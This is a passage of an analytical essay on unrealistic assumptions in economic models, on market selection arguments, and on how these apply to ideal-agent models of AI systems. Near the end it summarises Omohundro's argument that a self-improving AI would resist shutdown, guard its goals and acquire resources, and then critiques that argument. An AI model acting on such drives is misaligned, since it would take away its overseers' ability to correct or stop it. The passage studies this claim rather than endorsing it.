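Musgrave's case is weakest for heuristic assumptions. Nurmi complains that Musgrave states his conclusion without a clear argument, and offers a partial defense of Friedman. He rewrites "firms behave as if they were maximizing returns" as "if firms were maximizing returns, they would behave as we observe". The if-clause is false, but the hypothesis accounts for a wide range of behavior, so Nurmi thinks Friedman's dictum may hold here. Mäki (2000), in *Kinds of Assumptions and Their Truth*, also accepts Musgrave's argument except for assumptions made at an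 early step.

The economist Tony Lawson, whom Caamaño Alegre discusses, gives an example of how little such coverage can be worth. From "all polar bears eat snow" and "all snow-eaters are white" it follows that all polar bears are white. The conclusion is true, but we learn nothing about bears from the argument. The exception for early steps also helps a finished theory less. An economist who still relies on her false first step when she publishes a forecast is in effect claiming that its falsity no longer matters, which is a negligibility assumption.

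*In defense of unrealistic assumptions* recommends making assumptions even more unrealistic to make theories more fruitful. It argues that many sociologists who want realistic assumptions have confused a theory's assumptions with its scope conditions, which specify where the theory applies. But by "unrealistic" it means incomplete rather than untrue, so it disagrees with Musgrave less than it seems to. He can accept that a theory should leave out a great deal, provided that what it leaves out is negligible wherever the theory is supposed to apply.

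### How an assumption retreats

Musgrave also conjectured that economists change what they mean by an assumption when critics attack it. It may start as a negligibility assumption, become a domain assumption, and end as a heuristic one. Nurmi discusses Musgrave's example of an economist who assumes there is no government because he believes government activity hardly affects what he is studying. When he finds that it does, he restricts his theory to situations where governments do very little. If critics object that such situations are rare, he can reply that he only meant the theory as a first approximation. Because the wording of the assumption stays the same, readers may not notice that he no longer claims anything about their own economy.

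Newton's work on the planets shows that giving up an assumption can be progress. He first assumed that the planets pull on one another too weakly to matter. Once astronomers could observe the planets more precisely, this became a heuristic assumption, and he developed a theory of perturbations, which calculates how the planets disturb one another's orbits. He could do this because he had a law for the force he had neglected. An economist who leaves out government and has no theory of what governments do can only promise a correction. So when someone calls an assumption heuristic, it is reasonable to ask what the next step is.

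Restricting a theory to the domain where its assumptions hold tends to leave it with fewer cases as conditions are added. Caamaño Alegre reports the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's complaint that economists often build so many special assumptions into their models that the results can't be applied elsewhere. One of Cartwright's examples, a model of how workers lose skills, has around sixteen. If sixteen conditions each held independently in 90% of real cases, all of them would hold in about 19%.

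### What Mäki changed

Musgrave's version of the negligibility assumption refers to a "detectable" difference, and Mäki distinguishes detectable effects from negligible ones. Suppose that moving an airline to the top of the list raises its share of a booking agent's choices from 50% to 52%. A tester who tries each order 100 times probably can't tell this from chance, but one who tries each 10,000 times probably can. Whether the difference matters is a separate question, since it may matter to the airline but not to a traveler who only wants a reasonable flight.

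An effect can also go undetected without being negligible. An agent that sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 test payments without a mistake. A bank that used it for a million payments a day would misdirect about 100 of them.

Mäki's later paper *The truth of false idealizations in modeling* defines a negligible effect as one that is small enough, or irrelevant enough for some other reason, to be neglected for a given purpose and audience. If policy makers want an inflation forecast of a certain accuracy, whether an economist can leave out foreign trade depends on the size of its effect. A theorist who wants to show how one mechanism works may leave trade out however large its effect is. The assumption that foreign trade is negligible can therefore be true in the theorist's paper and false in the forecast.

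Mäki also introduced joint negligibility, which concerns the combined effect of several factors. If a booking agent has ten bad habits and each changes 1% of its choices, each may seem negligible, but together they could change up to 10%. Factors can also be negligible together but not separately. If half of a company's purchasing agents overestimate a price by $10 and the other half underestimate it by $10, each agent's error may be too large to ignore when predicting that agent's purchases, but the errors cancel in the average estimate.

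Mäki's other main amendment concerns Musgrave's method of replacing a false sentence with a related one that might be true. He points out that this can be done in two ways. "Foreign trade has a negligible effect on inflation" is a claim about the economy, and if it is true, it justifies leaving trade out. "Supposing that the economy is closed makes the equations easier to solve" is a claim about the supposition, and even if true, it gives no reason to believe the forecast.

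Mäki disagrees with Musgrave on whether scientists must eventually drop a false assumption that is not negligible. He defends Johann Heinrich von Thünen's model of farming around a single city, which assumes uniform soil and climate and no trade. These assumptions isolate how distance from the city, and with it transport costs, affects the way farmers use their land. The model helps us understand that effect even if nobody ever adds mountains and rivers. But Mäki warns that a model can fail because of what it leaves out. Biologists who consistently left out the heart or the brain would fail to represent the human body, and he thinks economists may fail in the same way if they explain a developing economy without its institutions.

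### Assumptions that make a problem solvable

In *Tractability assumptions and the Musgrave-Maki typology*, the philosopher of economics Frank Hindriks (2006) asks why scientists adopt assumptions they believe to be false. He calls a statement such as "competition is perfect" a first-order assumption. A second-order assumption is the reason for making a first-order one. In his restatement of Musgrave's point, first-order assumptions can often be false without harm, but second-order assumptions need to be true. He adds the tractability assumption, which is that a certain first-order assumption makes a problem solvable or easier to solve.

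The main example in Hindriks (2005), *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, is Robert Solow's 1957 method for measuring productivity growth. The method takes the growth in output and subtracts the growth in labor and in capital, each weighted by its share of costs. Those shares depend on marginal cost, which statistical agencies don't record. Solow assumed perfect competition, under which price equals marginal cost, so that he could use each input's share of income instead. He also assumed constant returns to scale, under which the shares add up to one, so he needed only one of them.

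Suppose output grows by 5%, capital by 3% and labor by 1%, and labor receives 70% of income. Solow's method gives productivity growth of 5 − 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 3.4%. But suppose firms charge 20% more than marginal cost. Labor's share of costs is then 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, capital's is 0.16, and productivity growth is 5 − 0.84 × 1 − 0.16 × 3 = 3.68%. Assuming that price equals marginal cost therefore understates productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points, and an economist who can't measure marginal cost would not detect the error.

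Economists later found ways to drop some of these assumptions. Robert Hall dropped perfect competition by assuming instead that productivity growth was constant apart from random variation, and Werner Roeger then found a method that needed neither assumption. Roeger's method explained more than 90% of the difference between two measures of productivity growth that should have agreed in theory. Hindriks thinks many economists regard this kind of work as progress, which conflicts with the view that they care only about predictions.

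He also finds that people can make the same assumption for different reasons. Hall thought changes in productivity were not an important cause of booms and recessions, so for him constant productivity growth was a negligibility assumption. Economists who think such changes do cause booms and recessions could use it only to make the equation solvable, if they used it at all.

Hindriks proposes replacing Musgrave's heuristic assumptions with tractability assumptions. Musgrave's term is still useful because it includes a commitment to drop the assumption later, and someone who only wants a solvable equation has not made that commitment. The commitment may be hard to keep. Knuuttila and Morgan, in *Deidealization*, question the common belief that scientists can reverse an idealization as easily as they made it.

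### The assumptions of an ideal-agent model

Nurmi has used Musgrave's three kinds to sort models of rational voters and politicians. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook looked for the perceptions and values that would make a person's observed behavior rational, and so treated departures from rationality as negligible. Other theorists restrict the models to disinterested actors and exclude altruism and ritual, which makes rationality a domain assumption. Nurmi thinks a whole rational-choice model can also be heuristic, since theorists often build one to find out what would happen if people were rational in some precise sense.

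Naudé's account of AI systems as economic man contains all three kinds of assumption. He argues that error correction will drive AI systems toward the ideal, which implies that their departures from it will eventually be negligible. He makes a domain assumption when he confines expected utility to small worlds. The penalty he subtracts for processing information corrects a heuristic assumption that computation is free. Evidence against one of these claims need not affect the others.

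Five assumptions are common in ideal-agent models of AI systems. The first is that a system's preferences stay the same whatever its prompt, the text a user or developer gives it. The second is that its probabilities are consistent, so that if it assigns a 70% chance to rain, it assigns a 30% chance to no rain. The third is that it has unlimited computation and can compare every option. The fourth is that there is a boundary between the agent and its environment, although many AI agents keep notes in files that they can rewrite, and it is unclear which side of the boundary the notes are on. The fifth is that each model is one agent, although developers can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, and each copy can play different characters.

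The table is this report's own application of Musgrave's three kinds to these assumptions. Each entry states the claim a modeler would be making, then the evidence that would count against it.

| Assumption | Negligibility | Domain | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences are stable across prompts | Rewording a request changes too few choices to matter. Against: paraphrases change more choices than the stated error allows. | The model covers one kind of request, such as bookings made through a fixed form. Against: preferences shift between bookings made through the form. | A later version will include the effects of wording. Against: the effects follow no rule that a later version could use. |
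| Probabilities are consistent | Inconsistencies are too small to change choices. Against: correcting the probabilities changes many choices. | The model covers only questions with plentiful records, such as tomorrow's weather. Against: the chances of rain and no rain do not add up to one. | A later version will describe how the system acts on inconsistent probabilities. Against: that version predicts no better. |
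| Computation is unlimited | More time to reason would change too few choices to matter. Against: the system often chooses differently when given more time. | The model covers only small problems, such as a choice among five flights. Against: the system picks a flight that is both slower and more expensive than another. | A later version will charge the system for computation. Against: a charge that fits one task fails on similar ones. |
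| A boundary separates agent and environment | The system's ability to change its own notes or instructions hardly affects its choices. Against: its choices change markedly after it edits them. | The model covers only systems that cannot make such changes. Against: it mispredicts a system that cannot. | A later version will treat the notes as something the system can act on. Against: nobody can add them without starting the model again. |
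| Each model is one agent | Copies and characters want such similar things that the differences do not matter. Against: copies with the same task work against one another. | The model covers one copy playing one character. Against: that copy's choices fit no single utility function. | A later version will describe several agents with separate aims. Against: that version predicts the copies' joint behavior no better. |

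The domain column is the easiest one to misuse. A modeler who says that her model applies "wherever preferences are stable" must be able to identify those cases before she sees whether the model works there. If she identifies them by the model's success, no observation can count against the model. The entries therefore describe domains that a tester can identify beforehand, such as bookings made through a fixed form.

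A modeler may also make some of these assumptions without writing them down. Mäki notes that an explicit idealization invites people to ask for a justification, while a silent omission is easily missed. Someone who writes "let the agent have utility function *U*" has already assumed a single agent with a boundary. Both assumptions may be harmless in a model of one program that books flights, but they may seriously distort a model of thousands of copies of a program that share notes.

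Arguments about highly capable AI systems can also reverse the retreat that Musgrave described. Someone may begin by assuming unlimited computation to simplify the reasoning, which is a heuristic assumption. If they then draw conclusions about how a real system will behave without putting the limits back, they are assuming that the limits are negligible for that behavior. That may be true, since a system with a great deal of computation may come close enough to one with no limits. But it needs a separate argument, because the original simplification doesn't support it.

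*Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions* (Mäki 2019) describes another use of idealizations, as benchmarks for measuring how far real cases deviate. A tester who counts how often a language model violates the axioms is using the ideal agent this way. She doesn't have to claim that the violations are rare, or that a better model will explain them.

### Two wrong choices in a hundred

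To call a departure from a model "negligible", we need to say how large it is. Suppose an AI agent departs from a utility model in 2% of its choices, each time independently of the others. The model predicts any one choice correctly 98% of the time, which is good enough for most purposes. Over 10,000 separate purchases it will be wrong about 200 times, and a shop that needs only a rough estimate of how much to stock can ignore those errors.

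Now suppose the agent carries out a 100-step task. With departures on 2% of its choices, the chance that it makes none is 0.98^100, or about 13%, compared with 37% at the 1% rate considered earlier. The chance of following the model exactly falls to about half after 34 steps. To have a 98% chance of completing all 100 steps without a departure, the agent could depart only about once in 5,000 choices.

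So a 2% rate is negligible for predicting a single choice, or the total of many separate ones, but far from negligible for predicting whether a long task goes exactly as the model predicts. How much this matters depends on whether one wrong step spoils the rest of the task, as it may in writing a computer program but not in ordering groceries. If the agent notices and reverses nine in ten departures before they do harm, the effective rate falls to 0.2%, and the agent completes about 82% of its 100-step tasks without a lasting error.

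The effects of several assumptions can also add up to a significant error, even if each is negligible alone. If each of the five assumptions in the table independently caused departures from the model in 2% of choices, the agent would depart from it in almost 10% of choices and would complete 100 steps without a departure about once in 24,000 attempts. A modeler who checked each assumption separately might still judge all five negligible.

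These figures change if the errors are correlated. Suppose the agent handles nine tasks in ten perfectly, but misunderstands the tenth and departs from the model at 20% of its steps. It still departs in 2% of its choices on average, but it now completes about 90% of its tasks without a departure, instead of 13%, because the departures are concentrated in the misunderstood tasks. Correlation can also lower the completion rate. If the agent made exactly two departures in every 100-step task, it would never complete one without a departure.

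A tester can tell which case applies by running the agent on many long tasks and counting those without errors. If the agent errs in 2% of its choices and far more than 13% of its 100-choice tasks have no errors, its errors cluster. She can't learn this by testing single choices, because the average error rate is the same in every case.

Correlation between copies affects how widely the number of errors varies. If 10,000 copies of an agent each make one choice and err independently 2% of the time, about 200 will be wrong, and the number will rarely be more than 30 away from that. If the copies all respond to the same input in the same way, 98% of the time none of them is wrong, and 2% of the time all 10,000 are. The average is still 200, but a supplier who planned for 200 wrong orders would be unprepared for 10,000. A tester has to give many copies the same input and compare their answers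 to find out how far they err together.

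## What corrects errors in markets

An as-if claim is more credible when something pushes behavior toward the model. An expert billiard player's shots match the physics because players who keep missing do not become experts. Economists have looked for similar pressures in markets. Firms that price badly may go bankrupt, investors who forecast badly may lose their money to better forecasters, and budgets and trading rules may limit the harm from foolish choices. These pressures exist, but they often favor behavior other than maximizing.

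### Firms that survive by luck or habit

Three years before Friedman's essay appeared, Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that a firm can't follow the instruction to maximize profit if it can't foresee the results of its actions. Suppose a workshop can launch a chair that will bring anything from a $20,000 loss to a $100,000 profit, or a table that will bring a profit of $20,000 to $40,000. Because the ranges overlap, nobody can say which product will earn more, and the owner can only decide which range he prefers. Friedman accepted the point and wrote of firms maximizing expected returns.

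Alchian proposed that economists ask which firms stay in business. Profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, however they made their decisions. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict that everyone still moving will soon be on it. If the gasoline supply moves to another road, the travelers stranded there can set off again, so the traffic shifts although no traveler has changed route.

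Alchian thought this explained why questionnaires like Lester's could not refute marginal analysis. Suppose every furniture maker says, truthfully, that he never changes his workforce when wages change. Some workshops make 100 chairs a week with 10 workers and machinery costing $1,000 a week, and others with 6 workers and machinery costing $3,500 a week. At a weekly wage of $600, a chair costs $70 to make in the first kind of workshop and $71 in the second. At $700, it costs $80 and $77. If chairs then sell for $78, the workshops with more workers lose money and eventually close. The industry ends up employing fewer workers per chair, as marginal analysis predicts, although no manager adjusted his workforce to the wage.

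*One analogy can hide another* (2009) observes that mainstream economists cherish Alchian's article as a defense of profit maximization. Alchian claimed only that a firm has to make a profit to survive. It can do so without maximizing profit if it is better than its actual competitors, just as a runner can win a slow race.

Long survival does not prove skill either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the player who won the first toss has lost his lead. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so after a thousand. So a firm's age is not evidence of good management unless we know how many firms started with it and what risks they took.

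Alchian thought that real firms, rather than acting at random, mostly copy whatever seems to have worked for others. The customary margins that Hall and Hitch's businessmen added to their costs may have begun that way. Firms also experiment, but he doubted that trial and error would lead them to the best policy. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of the rock it is on, but to reach the top of the mound it may first have to go down. In a changing market, a firm can't even tell whether a new policy is an improvement, because it can't compare the results with what the old policy would have brought under the same conditions.

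Friedman concluded something stronger from selection, that economists can accept the hypothesis of profit maximization largely because it summarizes the conditions for survival. He allowed that the immediate cause of a firm's behavior might be "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot." But when that behavior happens to match the choices of an informed maximizer, he argued, the firm prospers and gains the means to expand. Otherwise it can continue only if someone outside keeps supplying it with resources.

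Stephen Enke had already tried to connect the two positions in 1951. In a passage quoted in Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), he argued that if firms compete actively, only those that have come close to the best possible policy, by luck or by skill, will earn enough to stay in business in the long run.

### What selection needs from firms

Sidney Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, objected that selection can't work unless successful behavior persists. If 1,000 bakeries each pick a new price for bread at random every month, those that pick well this month will make money and open branches. But next month they and their branches will pick at random again and do no better than anyone else. Selection can spread good pricing only if bakeries that price well keep doing so and their branches follow the same practice. Friedman's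 "habitual reaction" can meet this condition, but his "random chance" can't. Alchian's travelers meet it because each one stays on the road he first picked.

Copying has a similar problem, because rivals can't easily learn why a baker is successful if he doesn't know himself. They may copy his prices when his profits come from his location. And if competition is weak, a badly run bakery may earn enough to stay open for decades, so bakers are under little pressure to improve.

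Selection can also choose only among habits that some firm already has. If the best-run bakery in town charges 10% too much, it may drive out its rivals without ever charging the right price. Even if a firm with an ideal policy exists, it may take a long time to prevail. Suppose it starts with 1% of an industry's capital and earns 10% a year, its rivals all earn 8%, and everyone reinvests everything. It would need about 250 years to own half of the industry.

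In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Winter and Richard Nelson modelled firms that follow decision rules and search for better ones. In one of their models, selection does what Friedman expected. Prices are fixed, all firms can use the same technology, and firms grow by reinvesting their earnings. One type of firm is the most profitable throughout, and it comes to dominate the industry.

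Nelson and Winter noticed that this depends on prices staying fixed. Suppose workshops that use a lot of wood and little labor are the most profitable while wood is cheap. As they grow, they bid up the price of wood, and workshops that use less of it pull ahead. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, studied what happens when firms' growth changes prices in this way and found that if the economy settles down, only profit maximizers remain. But it need not settle down, and in the meantime inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. An economist who assumed that all firms maximize profits could therefore be wrong about the economy even in the long run.

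When profits are uncertain, maximizing can also bankrupt a firm. In a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner (1999), which Blume and Easley describe, a firm's owners decide how much of its earnings to reinvest and how much to take as dividends. To maximize expected dividends, with later ones counting for less, they leave no more than a certain amount in the firm. A long enough run of losses will use up any such reserve. A firm that holds back more of its earnings is more likely to survive, but is worth less to its owners.

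### A coin that lands heads 60% of the time

A game of chance shows how maximizing an expected amount can conflict with surviving. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and gamblers can repeatedly bet any share of their wealth on heads at even odds. A gambler who wants the highest expected wealth stakes everything each time, because each dollar staked returns 0.6 × $2 = $1.20 on average. After ten rounds, her expected wealth is 1.2^10, or about 6.2, times what she started with. But she has nothing left unless the coin lands heads ten times in a row, which has a probability of 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. If it does, she has 1,024 times her starting wealth.

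A gambler who stakes 20% of his wealth on each toss of a coin multiplies it by 1.2 when he wins and by 0.8 when he loses. If he wins six tosses out of ten, his wealth grows by a factor of 1.2^6 × 0.8^4, or about 1.22, over the ten tosses. That is growth of about 2% per toss. The table compares four ways of betting on this coin.

| Share of wealth staked | Expected growth per round | Long-run growth per round | What $100 becomes after 60 wins in 100 rounds |
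|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | $450 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | $749 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | $78 |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin | $0 |

Staking 40% of wealth on each even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning loses money in the long run, although every bet is favorable, because it takes more than a 40% gain to recover from a 40% loss. The stake with the fastest long-run growth maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which is 0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*) when the gambler stakes a fraction *f*. This is greatest where 0.6/(1 + *f*) = 0.4/(1 − *f*), so *f* is 0.2. Gamblers call this the Kelly rule, after Kelly's 1956 paper.

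The gambler who stakes everything satisfies all four axioms, with utility equal to her wealth. So does a cautious gambler who stakes about 10%, with utility equal to −1 divided by his wealth. Someone who always stakes 20% out of family habit may have no utility function in mind, but over enough rounds he is almost certain to end up richer than either of them. Selection by wealth favors people who act as if their utility were the logarithm of wealth, and it can ruin people who maximize other utility functions.

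### Which investors end up with the money

Blume and Easley proved a version of this for markets in 1992. In a market, the odds are prices, which depend on what everyone else buys. In their model, traders buy claims that each pay out if a particular event happens, as a betting ticket pays out if a particular horse wins. Each trader has a rule for how much of his wealth to save and another for dividing his savings among the claims.

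They showed that if one trader's rules give his share of total wealth the highest expected growth rate, he eventually owns everything, and prices become what they would be if he were the only trader. A trader achieves this by saving at least as large a share of his wealth as anyone else and dividing it among the claims in proportion to their true probabilities. A maximizer with logarithmic utility, correct beliefs and enough patience would do this. Maximizers with other utility functions may not, and they can lose everything to traders whose rules are inconsistent with any kind of maximizing.

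For the coin, the winning rule puts 60% of savings on heads and 40% on tails. When each claim costs 50 cents and a winning claim pays $1, a trader who follows the rule multiplies his wealth by 1.2 or 0.8 on each toss, as the gambler who stakes 20% does. Now suppose he trades only with one equally rich person, who thinks the coin is fair and splits her savings evenly, and both reinvest everything. At first a claim on heads costs 55 cents, halfway between the 60 cents he thinks it is worth and the 50 cents she does. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, he is about 7.5 times as rich as she is, and the claim costs about 59 cents. The economist Paul Cootner described this process in 1964, arguing that traders who forecast share prices well would accumulate wealth and so bring prices closer to their true values.

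The utility function matters less in later theorems. Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, studied markets that offer a claim on every possible event, in which traders choose both their savings and their claims to maximize expected utility. If the traders are equally patient, the survivors are those with correct beliefs, whatever their attitudes to risk. A cautious choice of claims might make a trader fall behind if his saving rate were fixed, but here he can compensate by saving more.

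Traders with wrong beliefs lose everything in these markets. Someone who is sure the coin is fair is also sure that heads will come up half of the time in the long run. She is willing to give up everything she would own in a future where heads comes up 60% of the time, in exchange for a little more in the futures she thinks possible. But heads does come up 60% of the time, so she ends up with nothing.

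All the traders in these later theorems are maximizers from the start. The theorems therefore support the assumption that surviving investors have accurate beliefs, but they give no reason to think that markets turn people into maximizers.

### Random shoppers and random traders

Some predictions about markets come true without maximizers or selection. Gary Becker showed in 1962 that when consumers choose at random from what they can afford, demand still falls as the price rises. Suppose 1,000 households have $100 each and pick at random how much of it to spend on bread. If a loaf costs $5, a household can buy up to 20 loaves, and buys 10 on average. If the price doubles, it can buy at most 10, and buys 5 on average. About a quarter of the households buy more bread than before, but total sales fall by about half.

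The higher price makes the households poorer, but that explains only part of the drop. If each household also receives an extra $50, enough to pay for the average household's old purchases at the new price, it buys 7.5 loaves on average, still fewer than 10. An economist who sees people buy less bread when its price rises therefore learns very little about whether they maximize utility, because having a budget is enough to cause the drop.

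Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder did the same with trading. After the stock market crash of 1987, which many people blamed on computer trading, Sunder decided to teach a course on programs that trade. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls that the students first traded with one another in a double auction, six as buyers and six as sellers. Buyers could call out bids and sellers could call out asking prices at any time, and a trade took place when a bid met an asking price. Each seller knew only her own costs, for example $34 for her first unit and $46 for her second, and each buyer knew only what each unit was worth to him. Supply and demand met at a price between $82 and $86. Nobody in the market knew this, but the students' prices soon settled in the low eighties.

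The students then wrote programs to trade for them and asked Gode and Sunder to enter one too. Gode and Sunder's program had a single line of code. A seller asked for a random price between the cost of the unit and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and the unit's value. These "zero-intelligence" traders had no memory and learned nothing. Their only restriction was that they never proposed a price at which they would lose money. Gode and Sunder filled a market with twelve copies. Prices varied more than the students' had but came close to the predicted range. The programs achieved about 99% of the possible gains from trade, virtually the same as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months checking their software and found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

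Gode and Sunder (1993) compared students with two kinds of random trader under five patterns of supply and demand. According to Ladley's (2012) review, *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, the random traders that never proposed a trade at a loss achieved close to 99% of the possible gains, as did the students. Random traders without that restriction achieved about 90% or less, and their prices did not settle.

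The restriction works because it guarantees that every trade creates a gain. If a buyer who never bids more than an item is worth to her trades with a seller who never asks less than it costs him, the item must be worth more to her than it costs him. But the wrong people can still trade. Suppose one buyer values the item at $100 and another at $70, and one seller's cost is $40 and another's is $90. The best outcome is a single trade between the $100 buyer and the $40 seller, for a gain of $60. If the $70 buyer trades with the $40 seller first, and the $100 buyer then trades with the $90 seller, the total gain is only $30 + $10 = $40.

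Random bidding makes such mismatches less likely, since a buyer with a higher value tends to bid more. Gode and Sunder mathematically analysed a market with one worthwhile trade and an unlimited number of traders who ought to stay out. In the worst case, random traders still achieve about 80% of the possible gains on average.

Models of this kind have also done well outside the laboratory. Ladley reports that J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues (2005) modeled orders on the London Stock Exchange as arriving at random, at rates they estimated from the exchange's data. Their model explained 96% of the variation in the gap between the best bid and the best asking price.

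Economists disagree about how much of the result is due to the market rather than the traders. Sunder regards the no-loss rule as so weak that it hardly differs from the limits a market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that a market can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but not from bidding more than an item is worth to her, because only she knows that value. In their view, Gode and Sunder built some rationality into the traders and then attributed its effects to the auction.

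Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the random traders' prices converge. They report that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. Programs that learned from past bids which prices others were likely to accept had a median of 1.74, so fairly simple learning was enough to bring price variation close to the human level.

Other researchers have found that the result depends on details of the market. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten (1997) showed that random traders imitate people well when supply and demand are roughly symmetrical, and worse as they become less symmetrical. In Gode and Sunder's auction, each trade cancelled all outstanding bids and offers, so traders drew new random prices. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this feature and finds that the no-loss rule is then no longer enough for an efficient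 market. Gode and Sunder still established that a market can work almost perfectly when its traders are very far from maximizing, but their traders had to refuse losing trades and got many chances to find a good one.

### When correcting errors costs too much

A mistaken price can last much longer in the stock market than in a double auction for an unnamed item, because the value of a company's shares depends on profits many years ahead. The auction ends within minutes, and each student knows what a unit is worth to her. In 1990, J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann found that investors who act on mistaken beliefs, whom they called noise traders, can earn higher expected returns than well-informed investors, because their mistakes lead them to take more risk. Blume and Easley point out that this does not show that noise traders survive, since an investor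 with higher expected returns can still be ruined, like the gambler who stakes everything.

The same four economists argued in 1991 that overconfident investors can come to dominate a market. Their model fixes prices from outside, however, so Blume and Easley object that the investors are not really trading with each other. If overconfident investors dominated a real market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and better-informed investors might profit from them.

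Mistaken investors can win even in a model where prices respond. The theorems about correct beliefs assumed that traders can buy a claim on every possible event, which no real market offers. Blume and Easley give an example with fewer claims, in which overoptimistic traders push up the price of an asset. The rational traders see that it is too expensive, so their best choice is to save less and spend more now, which shrinks their wealth while the optimists' grows. Accurate information can also cost more than it is worth to some investors. In a model by Emanuela Sciubba in which traders have to pay for information, those who stay uninformed do not disappear.

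The people who correct prices are often arbitrageurs, who buy what is too cheap and sell what is too expensive. Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that arbitrageurs are least able to do this when prices are most wrong, because most of them invest other people's money. Suppose a share is worth $100 and sells for $120. A fund manager borrows shares and sells them, expecting to buy them back later for $100 each. If enthusiastic buyers push the price to $150 first, she has lost $30 a share on paper, even though the opportunity is now better than when she started. Clients who see only the loss may withdraw their money. She then has to buy the shares back at $150, which pushes the price up further, and she takes the loss despite being right about the share's value.

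### Five features these arguments rely on

Each argument here needs at least one of the following features, though not every argument needs all of them. Extending an argument to something other than a market, such as an AI system, requires finding a counterpart for each feature the argument uses.

- Budgets: Becker's households buy less bread when it costs more because they can't spend more than they have. An official who can draw on an unlimited account might buy more of everything.
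- Prices: a price turns a mistake into a loss of money that the person who makes it can notice. A school that charges no fees may teach badly for years without its accounts showing it.
- Loss and exit: people who make mistakes have to lose resources, and those who lose resources have to lose influence. A state airline that receives a subsidy every year can fly half-empty planes for decades.
- Someone who profits from others' errors: a candidate with inconsistent preferences loses nothing until he meets the dean, and a share stays overpriced unless someone has the money and the time to bet against it.
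- Many independent actors: random errors in buying bread cancel out only if the households don't all make the same one. Selection also needs firms with different habits to choose among, and the more closely firms copy one another, as Alchian thought they tend to, the fewer there are.

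## What might correct errors in AI systems

Drexler (2019) points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that researchers who study superintelligent systems took the rational, utility-directed agent from an idealized model of human decision makers. Nobody designed that model to fit AI, so anyone who applies it to AI needs a reason to expect AI systems to resemble it. Economists who defended the model for firms could point to bankruptcy as a corrective. Writers on AI have suggested that capable systems would correct their own inconsistencies, or that others would exploit those inconsistencies until the systems became consistent. A third pressure on AI systems, training, already acts on every language model.

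### Systems that repair themselves

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) claimed that self-improvement makes systems converge on a design that comes from von Neumann's work in microeconomics. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) described several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

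Steve Omohundro set out the argument step by step in a March 2008 talk, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). His example is a chess-playing robot. If the robot improves its own algorithms, it will play better from then on, so it has a strong reason to modify itself. But a modification that accidentally changed its goals would make it behave badly, by its present standards, for just as long. It therefore has reason to study itself closely and state its goals clearly before changing its code. If it has several goals, such as playing chess and checkers, it also has to decide how much each one counts, and a utility function records those weights.

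In Omohundro's example of inconsistent preferences, someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel even if nobody exploits them. Omohundro grants that competitors in markets and in nature also punish irrational behavior, but only the kinds they have already learned to exploit. A self-improving system could look for all its weaknesses and remove them, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". It would then become the rational agent of economics. From this he infers that even a chess-playing robot would protect its utility function from changes, resist being switched off and try to acquire resources.

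The robot in this argument already has a goal, foresees how its future versions will behave, and judges changes to itself by their effect on the goal. The argument therefore explains how a system close to the ideal might get closer, but it gives much less reason to think that a loose collection of skills and habits would start the process. The theorems about surviving investors have the same limitation, because they also start from maximizers.

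Repair also has a drawback that Omohundro does not discuss. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales imagines a system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. A consistent successor must lack one of these preferences. Suppose it prefers A to C instead of C to A. It will then pay to get A rather than C, which the original system will regard as paying to make things worse. The same problem arises whichever preference the successor loses. Omohundro's premise that a system guards its present goals therefore counts against the repair he expects, at least if the system cares about outcomes themselves and not who brings them about.

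Correcting errors can also take too much computation. A system looking for every three-way cycle among 1,000 options would have to check about 166 million triples, and just 30 yes-or-no features can produce more than a billion options. Bales reports an argument that behaving as if one maximized expected utility is no easier than actually doing so. On this argument, if the calculation is too long for any computer, an agent that always chose the option it recommends would have solved a problem that nobody can solve. Friedman's billiard player avoids this difficulty because he only has to be roughly right about a few kinds of shot. Bales thinks AI systems could avoid it in similar ways, by describing the world more coarsely or by approximating, so he expects approximate maximizers at best.

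It is also unclear whether capable systems would modify themselves at all. Bales doubts it, and Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, takes the opposite view from Omohundro's. A language model in ordinary use does not change its own weights, but it can reconsider an answer before giving it, and there is some evidence that this helps. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of the four axioms among language models, but substantially fewer when the models reasoned more. This corrects individual answers but leaves the weights unchanged, so the model has the same tendency to err with the next user.

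### Would inconsistency make a system incompetent?

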